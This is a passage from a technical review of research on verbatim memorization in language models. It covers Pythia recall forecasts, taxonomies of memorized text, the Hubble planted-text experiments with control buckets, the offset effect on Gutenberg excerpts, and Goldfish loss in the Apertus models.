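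The developer cares much more about these misses than about false alarms. After a miss, the developer pays to train the full model and then discovers that it can reproduce someone's address. A false alarm only leads the developer to abandon or change a cheap trial run unnecessarily.

Early checkpoints had the same weakness. After 16% of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized only half of the sequences that it would reproduce at the end. Recall did not pass 90% until training was about 86% complete, when there was little left to save. (An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints, because of an error in the analysis code.)

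For the same compute, a smaller model trained to the end can predict memorization better than a partial run of the largest model. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the full run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 58% as much as that of the largest one. The smaller model had a recall of 0.795, compared with 0.711 for the largest model stopped at 58% of its run. Biderman and colleagues also suggested placing sensitive passages early in the training data so that a partial run would include them. This suggestion depends on an earlier finding that a sequence's place in Pythia's training order doesn't affect whether the model memorizes it.

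When the team raised the required match from 32 tokens to 64, recall fell further, from 0.197 to 0.140 for the smallest model and from 0.795 to 0.775 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 32-token cut-off alone therefore does not explain the low recall.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

The list of matches contains Bible verses, software licences, runs of consecutive numbers and paragraphs from obscure web pages. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, argued that these should not all count as the same phenomenon. They sorted the matches from the models trained on deduplicated data into three categories:

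- **Recited:** the suffix occurs more than five times in the training data. One example is a Bible verse with 175 copies.
- **Reconstructed:** the suffix has five copies or fewer, and the sequence follows a simple template. Either it repeats a short unit, or it contains numbers that rise in equal steps while everything around them stays the same. A list of the numbers from 181 to 202 qualifies.
- **Recollected:** everything else, which means text with few copies and no template that the rules detect.

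The cut-off of five copies was based on the data. Perplexity separates memorized from unmemorized sequences best at six copies and becomes less informative as the number of copies increases. Cut-offs of one and ten worked no better in later tests.

The three categories grew at very different rates with model size:

| Category | 70 million | 1 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | 362,550 | 878,456 | 1,566,369 |
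| Reconstructed | 30,430 | 49,253 | 55,114 |
| Recollected | 18,468 | 105,163 | 249,733 |

Recited text makes up about 84% of the largest model's matches, even though deduplication had removed many repeats. From the smallest model to the largest, the amount of recollected text grew more than thirteenfold, while reconstructed text less than doubled, presumably because small models can already continue a counting sequence.

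This limits how well a small model can forecast what a larger one will memorize. Even if the largest model memorized every recollected sequence that the smallest one did, the smallest model's recall for this category could not exceed 18,468 ÷ 249,733, or about 7%. The limit is 23% for recited text and 55% for reconstructed text. Private information is likely to have few copies and no template, which would place it in the recollected category, where a small trial model is least useful as a warning.

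Prashanth and colleagues also followed the largest model through training, and again the share of recollected text rose. Reconstructed text made up 3.0% of matches 86% of the way through training and 2.9% at the end, so their counts don't support the sudden increase in reconstruction they describe near the end.

They then tried to predict which sequences the model had memorized, using features such as perplexity, the number of copies and the rarity of the tokens. Separate statistical models for each category did better overall than one model for all sequences, but produced many false positives for recollected text. Rare tokens made recollection less likely. Except for templates, sequences with unusual prefixes were more likely to be memorized, perhaps because an unusual prefix points to a single continuation.

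Beyond five copies, the number of copies hardly affected the prediction, although the extraction rate in the GPT-Neo experiment kept rising up to 900 copies. The prediction also used perplexity, which falls as the model trains on more copies, so perplexity probably already accounted for much of the effect.

### Is recollected text really rare?

The recollected category is the weak point of this scheme because the researchers counted only exact copies. One of their examples is a passage from the Gospel of Luke with four exact copies. The Bible is common on the web, but its translations and verse numbering vary. Their examples of recollected code include obvious templates that the rules missed.

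Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the categories match differences in the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. If recollection is a separate process, it should produce a distinctive pattern in these weights. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's category from its attention weights alone.

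The networks assigned about a third of recollected text to other categories, most often to reconstructed text. Dentan and colleagues then compared 54 possible schemes, and the best one ignored the number of copies. It labels a match *guessed* if it follows a template or if at least half of the suffix overlaps with the prefix, and *recalled* otherwise. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on the worst category was 89.0% with this scheme, compared with 64.7% with the original one. Three classes, including unmemorized text, are easier to tell apart than four, but the gap remains after adjusting for chance.

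Dentan and colleagues concluded that memorization from a few copies may be an illusion. They cite earlier work that traced most apparent cases to near-duplicates or undetected templates, including experiments that injected sequences into Pythia checkpoints. The attention results alone don't establish this. Two sequences can produce similar attention patterns even if the model saw one five times and the other five thousand, and the networks had no access to the feed-forward layers, where models also store information.

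*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, September 2026) did find a difference. It compared four classes of 32 sequences each, after removing templates and code. One class was recited text and another was recollected text. The other two were controls that the final model does not complete, one with more than five copies and one with five or fewer. Because the controls come from the training data, the comparison shows how memorized text differs from other training text, but it can't measure how often a model completes text it has never seen.

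At each checkpoint, Eichin and colleagues calculated how a training step on other data would change the model's prediction of each sequence. This other training tended to undo what the model had learned about recited text, but it harmed predictions of recollected text much less. That would explain why some sequences need many copies in the training data to stay memorized, with each copy reversing some of the loss, while others need only a few.

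Eichin and colleagues also found that the model began to predict recollected sequences better than the controls after about 1,000 steps. By then it had read only 0.7% of its training data, and even a sequence with five copies would have had roughly a 5% chance of appearing at all. They read this early advantage as a sign of early memorization, but most of it must come from something else, probably near-duplicates or text that is easier to predict.

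The early differences helped with forecasting. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, a classifier based on the model's prediction error and the new measurements identified memorized sequences with 90.6% accuracy in the 1-billion-parameter model. However, half of the test sequences were memorized. If only 1.6% were, as in the full Pythia test, a classifier that was right 90% of the time on both memorized and non-memorized sequences would wrongly flag about seven sequences for every one it flagged correctly.

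### How stable are the labels?

An exact-match label can change for trivial reasons, which affects every study that reuses the list. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro disabled about 39% of the attention heads (the components that compute attention weights) in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The altered model's perplexity on a standard benchmark improved slightly, but it completed only 2,875 of 20,000 sequences from the list at 32 tokens. Without partial scores, we can't tell how many of the other 17,125 it still reproduces almost perfectly.

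Rerunning even an unaltered model may not reproduce the list exactly. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce between 10% and 20% of the labelled matches they sampled. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and the team suspects that tiny numerical differences between computer set-ups were the cause. Greedy decoding is certain to give the same output for a prompt only if the arithmetic is identical, because a rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. The list for the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 1.7 million entries. If the same share of the whole list failed on another machine, 170,000 to 340,000 entries would no longer match, though some near misses would presumably become matches.

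## Hubble and other planted texts: what a control bucket measures

Tests on finished models such as GPT-Neo and Pythia can't fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of how easy a text is to continue. Researchers can separate the two by planting texts in the training data and randomly choosing how many copies of each to insert. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR in 2026, did this with a family of models.

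### Why chance should set the number of copies

The gap in completion rates between sequences with many copies and those with one can overstate the effect of repetition. Suppose a model completes 40% of the sequences with 100 copies in its training data and 2% of those with one copy, a gap of 38 points. If a quarter of the 100-copy sequences are number lists and templates that the model would have completed after a single copy, repetition accounts for only 15 of the 40 points.

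To put this generally, let Y(n) be 1 if the model would complete a given sequence after training on n copies of it, and 0 if it would not. The effect of the copies is Y(n) − Y(0), averaged over many sequences. A training run reveals only one of these two values for each sequence, because each sequence has only one copy count. Comparing two groups of sequences therefore gives

rate in bucket n − rate in bucket 0 = effect of n copies + (rate bucket n would have had with no copies − rate in bucket 0)

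The term in brackets measures how much the two groups differed to begin with. In natural data, nobody knows its size. If texts are assigned to buckets at random, the term is zero on average because every bucket gets about the same share of easy and famous texts, even if the experimenters don't know which texts are easy. Chance can still leave the buckets slightly unequal, but this imbalance shrinks as the buckets grow.

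### The design of Hubble

Wei and colleagues started from DCLM, a filtered and deduplicated collection of web pages. They trained eight main models, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), amount of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and data version. The "standard" models trained on the web pages alone, while the "perturbed" models trained on almost the same pages in the same order, with the planted texts spliced in. Each perturbed model therefore has a standard counterpart that never trained on the planted texts.

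The planted texts include biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. The ones most relevant to verbatim recall are 1,000-character passages from three sources: Project Gutenberg books with more than 5,000 downloads, Gutenberg books with fewer than 100, and Wikipedia articles written after the DCLM pages were collected. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each passage to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The passages inserted 0 times form the control bucket, and they come from the same sources and go through the same test as the others.

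For every text with 256 copies, there are roughly two with 64, five with 16, ten with four, ten with one, and 28 with none, which are the controls. If 1,000 passages have one copy, about 2,800 are controls and only about 100 have 256 copies. A large control bucket is useful because its match rate should be close to zero, and measuring a rate that low takes many passages. If none of the 2,800 controls match, the true baseline rate is probably below about 0.1%. With 100 passages, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, which narrows as the rate approaches 100%.

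A copy count is only accurate if the web pages in the corpus don't contain other copies. The team therefore searched the corpus for the planted texts and removed 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the total. For texts longer than 40 tokens, they looked for shared runs half as long as the text. A 1,000-character passage has roughly 200 tokens, so a page quoting 60 of them could have stayed in the corpus. These partial quotes should be equally common in every bucket, which is another reason to have a control bucket.

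The team inserted each copy whole, between two ordinary documents, and put at most one in any training sequence. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not harm the models' general abilities. To check whether the categories of planted text affected each other, the team also trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one category. Each model behaved like the main one on its own category.

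### Verbatim recall

Wei and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate 100 more. An exact match required all 100 to agree with the original, which is stricter than the usual 50-token match. They also measured each passage's average log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the passage a higher probability.

The two measures detected memorization at different numbers of copies. On Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave significantly higher likelihoods to passages with four copies. Its exact-match rate showed no significant difference at four copies and began to rise only at 16. An exact-match test therefore misses the effect of four copies, which is too weak to make the model recite 100 tokens.

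Membership inference, the task of telling training text from other text, makes the effect easier to quantify. One simple method compares the model's loss (its prediction error) on inserted passages and on control passages. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. For passages from little-read Gutenberg books, the models trained on 500 billion tokens scored as follows:

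| Copies | 1B perturbed | 8B perturbed | 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The larger model needed fewer copies. Its score at 16 copies is about the same as the smaller model's at 64.

The last column checks the random assignment. The standard model trained on none of these passages, so its true score is 0.5 in every row and any departure is due to chance. If the top bucket holds about 100 passages, chance could easily produce a score of 0.545. The first row's score of 0.539 after one copy is weak evidence of memorization, because the standard model scored 0.522 on the same passages without training on them.

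Wei and colleagues expected the models to memorize popular books better than obscure ones, because the web has more text about them. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter models and a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models.

### Larger corpora and earlier insertions

On nearly all tasks, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. A text with 256 copies appeared about once every 190 training updates in the shorter run and once every 930 in the longer one, which left more time between copies for other training to erase what the model had memorized.

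Hubble concludes that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. The experiment shows that the copy count alone is not enough to predict memorization. A stricter test would compare, say, 64 copies in the smaller corpus with 320 in the larger, where the frequency is the same, but the design has no 320-copy bucket. Even without that test, thresholds from one training run, such as the number of copies at which GPT-Neo reached a given extraction rate, don't carry over to a model trained on much more text.

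Memorization also depends on when the copies appear in training. The team trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of the run. When all the copies fell in the first quarter, the final model did not memorize them by the team's measures. When they fell in the last quarter, it memorized more than the model with copies spread over the whole run.

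In checkpoints saved every 2,000 updates, the log-likelihood of Wikipedia passages with 256 copies rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked after the last one, and then declined. By the last quarter of training, the learning rate had fallen to about a quarter of its peak, which made updates smaller. Late copies still had a stronger effect, so their recency must have more than made up for the smaller updates.

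### Why a model completes control passages

A control passage has no planted copies, so if the model completes one, something else must be responsible. The passage may be predictable. In Hubble, even the standard models often produced the right nationality for an invented person when given only the name, because names are correlated with nationalities. Similarly, a model can produce fifty tokens of a numbered list by continuing the pattern, without having memorized it.

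Alternatively, the model may have memorized the passage from copies outside the experiment. This is a particular risk when researchers plant texts in a model that has already been through ordinary training. The opening of a famous novel is a poor control passage for such a model, because the earlier training data probably included it hundreds of times.

The planted texts can also raise the control rate. Wei and colleagues found this in ELLie, a set of short language puzzles about sentences with missing words. The standard models scored close to zero, but the perturbed models scored above 50% even on puzzles with no inserted copies. Many of the puzzles share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Random assignment had put some puzzles with the same first sentence in the control bucket and others in the 16-copy bucket, so the perturbed models had in effect trained on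 the controls. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution.

Three checks help to tell these explanations apart:

| Why the model completes a control passage | Does the model complete it before the insertions? | Does the untreated twin complete it? | What does a search of the original corpus find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is predictable | Yes | Yes | Possibly nothing |
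| Pre-existing memorization | Yes | Yes | Exact copies or near-duplicates |
| Similar planted texts | No | No | Nothing; the similar text is among the insertions |

Testing before insertion takes only one extra run of the test. It works well for fine-tuning, where the starting point is a capable model. It is less conclusive when the starting point is an early checkpoint. If that checkpoint already completes the passage, the later copies can't be the reason, but if it fails and the finished model succeeds, the model may have memorized the passage or improved enough to predict it without memorizing it.

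A twin avoids that difficulty because it has had just as much training. But it also trained on the ordinary web pages, including any leftover copies, so comparing the two models can't separate predictable text from pre-existing memorization. That requires searching the training data, which isn't possible without access to it. An exact search will also miss near-duplicates, and finding a copy doesn't prove that the model relied on it. For example, a widely printed multiplication table has many copies but is also predictable.

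When a model's training data is secret, researchers can use a text newer than the model as a control. Cooper and colleagues used three chapters of *The People's Dictator* as a negative control for Llama 2. None of the fifty-token tests on those chapters produced a match in three model sizes. On *The Great Gatsby*, the greedy extraction rate was 0.47% in the smallest model and 7.24% in the largest. One new book is a rough control for an older, much more famous one, but the result suggests that models almost never complete fifty tokens of unseen fiction by luck.

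### Subtracting the baseline rate

The estimate of what the copies added is a subtraction:

effect of n copies = rate in bucket n − rate in control bucket

Suppose a tester plants 500 passages from obscure books 64 times each and keeps 1,000 similar passages as controls. After training, the model completes 190 of the planted passages (38%) and 5 of the controls (0.5%). The copies raised the rate by 37.5 percentage points. Both rates have sampling error, and the standard error of the difference is

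SE = √( r_n(1 − r_n)/N_n + r_0(1 − r_0)/N_0 )

where r is a rate and N the number of passages in its bucket. Here it comes to 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 33 to 42.

Now suppose the tester repeats the experiment with famous books, in a model that has already trained on much of the web. The results might be:

| | Obscure books | Famous books |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with 64 planted copies | 38% | 58% |
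| Rate in the control bucket | 0.5% | 30% |
| Difference | 37.5 points | 28 points |
| Difference as a share of passages not already completed | 37.7% | 40% |

Without the controls, the planted copies would seem to have worked much better on the famous books. The subtraction reverses the order. But that comparison is unfair as well, because the model already completes 30% of the famous passages and additional copies can't turn those into new matches. Only the other 70% could change. Dividing the difference by this remainder,

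(r_n − r_0) / (1 − r_0)

gives 40% for famous books and 37.7% for obscure ones, which is practically the same. The adjustment assumes that the planted copies never make the model fail on a passage it could already complete.

The 30% completed in the control bucket can include text the model had already memorized. Suppose a corpus search finds older copies for 280 of the 300 completed controls. Then the model may have already memorized up to 28% of the famous passages, and only about 2% would be completions with no known copy. Someone who wants to measure the effect of the new copies should report the difference of 28 points (58% minus 30%). A publisher who wants to know how much of its books the model can recite would care about nearly all of the 58%, and subtracting the baseline would hide about half of that memorization.

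Subtraction also works only for groups, so it doesn't identify which of the famous passages the model would have completed anyway. With a twin model, the tester can run each passage through both models and find those that only the treated one completes.

Researchers can also keep the baseline low by testing passages before assigning copy counts and discarding any that a model already completes. This makes a small experiment more precise, but its results no longer apply to famous passages.

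Other studies use control texts differently. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, uses Project Gutenberg excerpts that the models never trained on as the baseline for its textual overlap score. Cooper and colleagues use matched unseen text to decide how high the suffix probability must be for an individual passage to count as memorized.

Developers could apply the same reasoning to benchmark scores. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that a developer plant some test questions at known rates. The developer can then use those questions to measure how strongly memorization inflates the score and estimate what the model would have scored without contamination. The team tested the idea on Hubble, where a good correction should recover the standard twin's score. Corrections based on signs of memorization,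 on predictions of which answers would be correct, or on both came closer to that score than the uncorrected score did.

### New text in old Pythia checkpoints

Another way to rule out earlier copies is to plant text written after the model's training data was collected. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, collected 100 passages of 256 tokens published after 2020, when the Pile's coverage ends. The passages came from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, novels and code in new programming languages. The team checked that no passage shared more than 50 characters with the Pile, where fifty tokens average 127 characters.

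Two runs then resumed training from a saved Pythia checkpoint. The control run continued with the original data. The treatment run used the same data, except that a new passage replaced an ordinary one at regular intervals. Because both runs started from the same weights, any difference between them must come from the passages.

Huang and colleagues measured the length of the longest match instead of applying a fifty-token cut-off. They prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from a passage, generated 64 tokens each time by greedy decoding, and recorded how far the best output agreed with the original. They skipped prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the answer. Using so many prompts per passage should reveal memorized stretches that a single prefix would miss.

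To test whether one copy is enough for a model to memorize a passage, researchers put a passage in the first batch of the resumed training and tested the model every ten updates for 200 updates. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with 128 sequences per batch, the average match peaked at about 12 tokens. Larger batches produced shorter matches, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The learning rate was also about twice that of the original training at the same stage, which should have made memorization easier. A model of this size is therefore very unlikely to memorize fifty tokens of an arbitrary text from one copy, though larger models might.

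This raises the question of why Pythia completes some sequences that seem to occur only once or twice in the Pile. Huang and colleagues sorted the rarest 6% of the sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced:

- 54% were templates, usually with the variable part already in the prompt.
- 21% were variants of other text in the Pile, with different spacing, punctuation or wording.
- 17% were repeated units or ordered lists.
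- 8% combined common phrases according to a rule that the prompt made clear.

The variants are clear cases of pre-existing memorization that an exact count missed. The lists are mostly predictable. The templates are harder to classify, because a model has to learn a template from somewhere but can do so without memorizing the particular sequence that the tester drew.

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, a shorter account by the same researchers, gives a medical example. The prompt is the start of a list of abbreviations for liver enzymes, and the model spells out the remaining names exactly as in a document that occurs once in the Pile. A checkpoint from before the model reached that document produced the same words, so the document can't have been their source. The enzyme names surely appear in many other documents.

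The team also planted passages 40 times in a 160-million-parameter model and 20 times in a 2.8-billion-parameter one, starting from checkpoints after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 updates. Passages planted in later checkpoints produced longer matches. Since later checkpoints also predict text better, some of the increase could have come from better prediction rather than memorization. To test this, the team shuffled the tokens of each passage into a random order, which makes them almost impossible to predict without memorization. The matches were usually shorter than for normal text, but they still grew with later checkpoints. Better models therefore seem to memorize more as well as predict better.

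### Invented documents

A document about events that never happened can't have earlier copies on the web, whatever its publication date. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about 100 made-up events. A news article with invented facts can still be easy to continue if it follows a standard formula, so the team checked for this with a fifty-token test.

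They fine-tuned several Llama and Gemma base models on batches of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. For each event, they held back one document in each style as a control. They then prompted the models to generate the last fifty tokens of each document and counted exact matches.

Before fine-tuning, the match rate was close to zero, so the endings were neither predictable nor already memorized. The rate on the training documents rose with each pass through the data until the strongest models reproduced all of the endings, while the rate on the held-back documents stayed close to zero. Subtracting such a low baseline would hardly change the result here.

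The held-back documents were a demanding control because they described the same events in the same styles as the training documents. Because of this overlap, the models' loss on the held-back documents fell at first, then rose as the models overfitted. The models also got better at multiple-choice questions about events that the team had left out of training entirely, probably because the invented documents resemble each other more than intended. So a control group from the same source can shift on measures such as loss or short answers while its fifty-token match rate stays near zero. ELLie failed as a control because its answers were short and its items nearly identical.

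To check whether the fine-tuning procedure caused the gains, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained a model on the web text alone. It showed no comparable improvement on the invented material.

In both fine-tuning experiments and resumed training, the planted texts are among the last things the model trains on, and the test follows soon afterwards. Hubble's models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, even with 256 copies. A match rate measured right after fine-tuning is therefore probably higher than the same number of copies would produce if they came early in a long training run.

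## Project Gutenberg excerpts: repetition, position and a null result

A fifty-token match is only a sentence or two, so it doesn't show how much further a model could recite. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 8,192-token excerpts from Project Gutenberg books and found that the result depends heavily on where in the excerpt the prefix begins.

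### Reciting whole excerpts

The team trained Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. The training text was 98% educational web pages and 2% book excerpts. Each excerpt exactly filled the context window, the text that the model processed at once in training. Each repetition bucket held 500 randomly chosen excerpts, with between 1 and 128 copies per excerpt in a single pass through the data.

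Xu and colleagues then prompted each model with the first fifty tokens of an excerpt and used greedy decoding. The table gives the longest exact match in each bucket, with the number of excerpts that reached that length in brackets:

| Copies | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
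| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

No excerpt with fewer than eight copies produced a fifty-token match. At 128 copies, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens verbatim, almost the whole excerpt, for 248 of the 500 excerpts. If every token had the same independent chance of error, this success rate would mean about one error in 11,000 tokens.

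The numbers in brackets are not extraction rates for the fifty-token test. At 128 copies, the smallest model reproduced one excerpt for 7,000 tokens, but many other excerpts may have matched for fifty tokens.

Eight copies is not a firm threshold either. Two matches in 500 is a rate of 0.4%, and a bucket of this size with no matches can't rule out a rate that low. Perplexity showed an effect at lower counts, falling for the largest model from 16.1 on excerpts with one copy to 9.0 with four and 3.4 with eight. Log-likelihoods in Hubble showed the same pattern.

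Larger batches, in which a model processes more text between updates, also led the 1-billion-parameter model to recite more of the excerpts that had over 32 copies. In the Pythia experiments with a single copy, larger batches had produced shorter matches. Larger batches mean fewer updates between copies, which may give the model less time to forget. That would help only with repeated text, but neither study tested this explanation.

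### Rouge-L and the longest common substring

Almost no output matches the true suffix exactly over hundreds of tokens, so Xu and colleagues also used two measures of partial overlap. Rouge-L finds the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the true suffix. The longest common substring is the longest such series without gaps, and its length can also be expressed as a share of the suffix.

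In the earlier example, the suffix is "nine and closes at six every day except public holidays" and the model writes "nine and then closes at six every day except public". The position-by-position score was 0.2, but Rouge-L is 0.9 because nine of the ten words appear in the right order. The longest common substring starts at "closes" and has seven words, which gives 0.7.

Rouge-L has a high baseline. Two unrelated 500-token suffixes score about 0.18, or 90 tokens, presumably because common words and punctuation often appear in the same order by chance. The longest common substring between the output and the original has a much lower baseline, averaging four or five tokens for excerpts with a single copy.

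With 500-token prefixes, the largest model's average Rouge-L was 0.19 at eight copies, 0.37 at 16, 0.71 at 32 and 0.97 at 128. The average at 16 copies could mean that the model reproduced parts of every excerpt, or that it reproduced about 23% of them completely and the rest not at all. The average longest common substring was 0.23, which fits the second possibility well.

### The offset effect

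The offset is the number of tokens between the beginning of the excerpt and the beginning of the prefix. Recall is highest at offset 0, where the prefix starts at the beginning of the training window, and drops sharply at offsets of only 64 or 128 tokens. Xu and colleagues call this the offset effect.

In one example with 128 copies and a 500-token prefix, the smallest model reproduced the suffix almost perfectly at offset 0. At offset 128, it got only the first few tokens right, and at 2,048 it produced scattered fragments followed by a loop of similar sentences. Larger models didn't overcome the problem. The 3-billion-parameter model recalled more than the smallest one at offsets of 64 and 128, but the 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion one.

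The likely reason is that the model's context always included the same opening when it trained on the later tokens of an excerpt. Xu and colleagues think the model uses the opening as an anchor for retrieving the rest. A prefix from offset 128 lacks that anchor, and its tokens also sit 128 positions earlier than they did in training.

To test whether the anchor was the special marker that opens every document, the team retrained the smallest model so that it could not attend to the marker. Recall at offset 0 barely changed, so the opening words are enough to serve as the anchor. At offset 50, Rouge-L rose by up to 0.08, or about 40 tokens, but the offset effect remained.

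In another experiment, the team replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each copy with text from other randomly chosen excerpts and prompted the models from the part that still repeated. Average Rouge-L stayed near 0.18 even after 256 copies. The 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity still fell from 82 with one copy to 3.5 with 256, which shows that it had learned a great deal about the text. At a perplexity of 3.5, a typical fifty-token suffix would have a probability of about 1 in 10²⁷, so sampling many times would not recover the suffix either.

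Xu and colleagues suggest placing sensitive text deep in the context window as a protection. But their experiment both moved the repeated text away from the start of the window and put different text before each copy, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the result.

### Why longer prefixes helped in earlier tests

Carlini and colleagues found that longer prefixes extract more text. At offset 0, Xu and colleagues found the reverse in their two smaller models, which recalled most with prefixes of about fifty tokens. Their largest model recalled about as much at every prefix length. At other offsets, longer prefixes helped all three models, but never enough to match the recall at offset 0.

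The results are compatible if most of the GPT-Neo prefixes began partway through a training window. This is likely, because Carlini and colleagues sampled sequences by length and number of copies. Xu and colleagues list that experiment among those that prompt from document openings, but the sampling procedure did not restrict sequences to openings.

The decline at offset 0 doesn't prove that additional context is harmful, either. A fifty-token prefix tests the model on tokens 51 to 550, while a 5,000-token prefix tests it on tokens 5,001 to 5,500. The smaller models may simply have memorized the later pages less well. This is hard to disentangle, because

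position of the suffix = offset + prefix length

and changing any one of these three always changes another.

A test that always uses document openings may therefore measure recall where it is strongest. The Pythia test uses only openings, so its rate of 1.62% may be too high for the rest of the text. The bias is probably smaller than in the Gutenberg experiment, where every copy of an excerpt occupied the same position in the window, because a licence or a famous quotation appears at many positions on the web.

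Satvaty and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary memorized text is less fragile. The documents they placed before the prefix also pushed it deeper into the context window, yet passages with a high suffix probability nearly always stayed above the extraction threshold. The passages that crossed the threshold were close to it, and more fell below it than rose above it.

Testing only a book's opening can also miss memorized text. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about twelve windows of 8,192 tokens, only one of which starts at the first page. Testers seldom know where the other windows began, so they need to try prefixes from many places in the book.

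### Goldfish loss and the Apertus models

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method to prevent recitation. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to predict every token. Goldfish loss skips a fixed share of them, so the model receives these tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original text.

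A hash function turns the preceding tokens into a seemingly random number, which determines whether training skips the next token. Training therefore skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. If the choice varied from copy to copy, the model would eventually be trained on every token in the passage.

Skipping tokens during training protects long passages more than short ones. In an example from Hans and colleagues, the model predicts memorized tokens with probability 0.999 and skipped tokens with probability 0.95. If training skips one token in three, the chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77% to 1%, but the chance of reciting 16 tokens falls only from 98% to 75%.

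Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, used Goldfish loss to train the two Apertus models, which come from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters, and each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team inserted Project Gutenberg excerpts into the training data 1 to 128 times and kept a control bucket. They then prompted the models with the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of each excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original text.

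Both models scored about the same on the repeated excerpts as on the control bucket, at every number of copies. With 500-token prefixes and greedy decoding, the larger model's average Rouge-L was 0.178 on the controls and 0.188 on excerpts with 128 copies, a difference of five tokens. Xu and colleagues had estimated from their own models that a 70-billion-parameter model without such protection might memorize an excerpt after two or three copies.

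Repetitive output can also cause low overlap, and the larger model often repeated itself under greedy decoding. The team therefore tried nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the more probable tokens. The output became about as varied as real text, but Rouge-L stayed between 0.175 and 0.180.

However, the copies did affect the greedy output, which contained about 42 more distinct tokens for excerpts with 128 copies than for the controls. Hans and colleagues also found that membership inference still works on models trained with Goldfish loss, with only slightly lower accuracy.

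### How much the null result shows

Goldfish loss is probably not the only reason Apertus memorized so little. In Xu's corpus, an excerpt with 128 copies appeared once every 650 million tokens on average. In the first 9 trillion tokens of Apertus's training, an excerpt with the same number of copies appeared about once every 70 billion tokens. Given the dilution seen in Hubble, Apertus might have memorized little even with ordinary training. Confirming this would require training an otherwise identical model without Goldfish loss, and a second run of that size would be very expensive.

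A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues helps separate the two causes, because they also trained their models with Goldfish loss, using the settings Apertus later adopted. At 128 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model's Rouge-L scores stayed below 0.4, whereas most excerpts scored above 0.95 with ordinary training. But overlap still rose with model size and number of copies. Goldfish loss therefore greatly reduced recitation without eliminating it, and the larger corpus probably explains much of the remaining reduction.

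An average over 500 tokens could also hide some short exact matches. Apertus skips 2% of tokens, so a fifty-token suffix contains one skipped token on average, and about 36% of such suffixes contain none. For the larger model under greedy decoding, the longest common substring averaged 0.013 of the suffix at 128 copies and 0.010 in the control bucket. A shared run of fifty tokens would raise one excerpt's score by about 0.09, so the difference between the averages could come from such runs in roughly 3% of excerpts. Cooper and colleagues note more generally that a negative result from one extraction procedure doesn't carry over to another.

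Most of the prefixes started at offset 0, which should favour recall. The longest prefixes are less informative than they look. Apertus trained on these excerpts in windows of 4,096 tokens, so a 5,000-token prefix doesn't recreate any context the model had in training.

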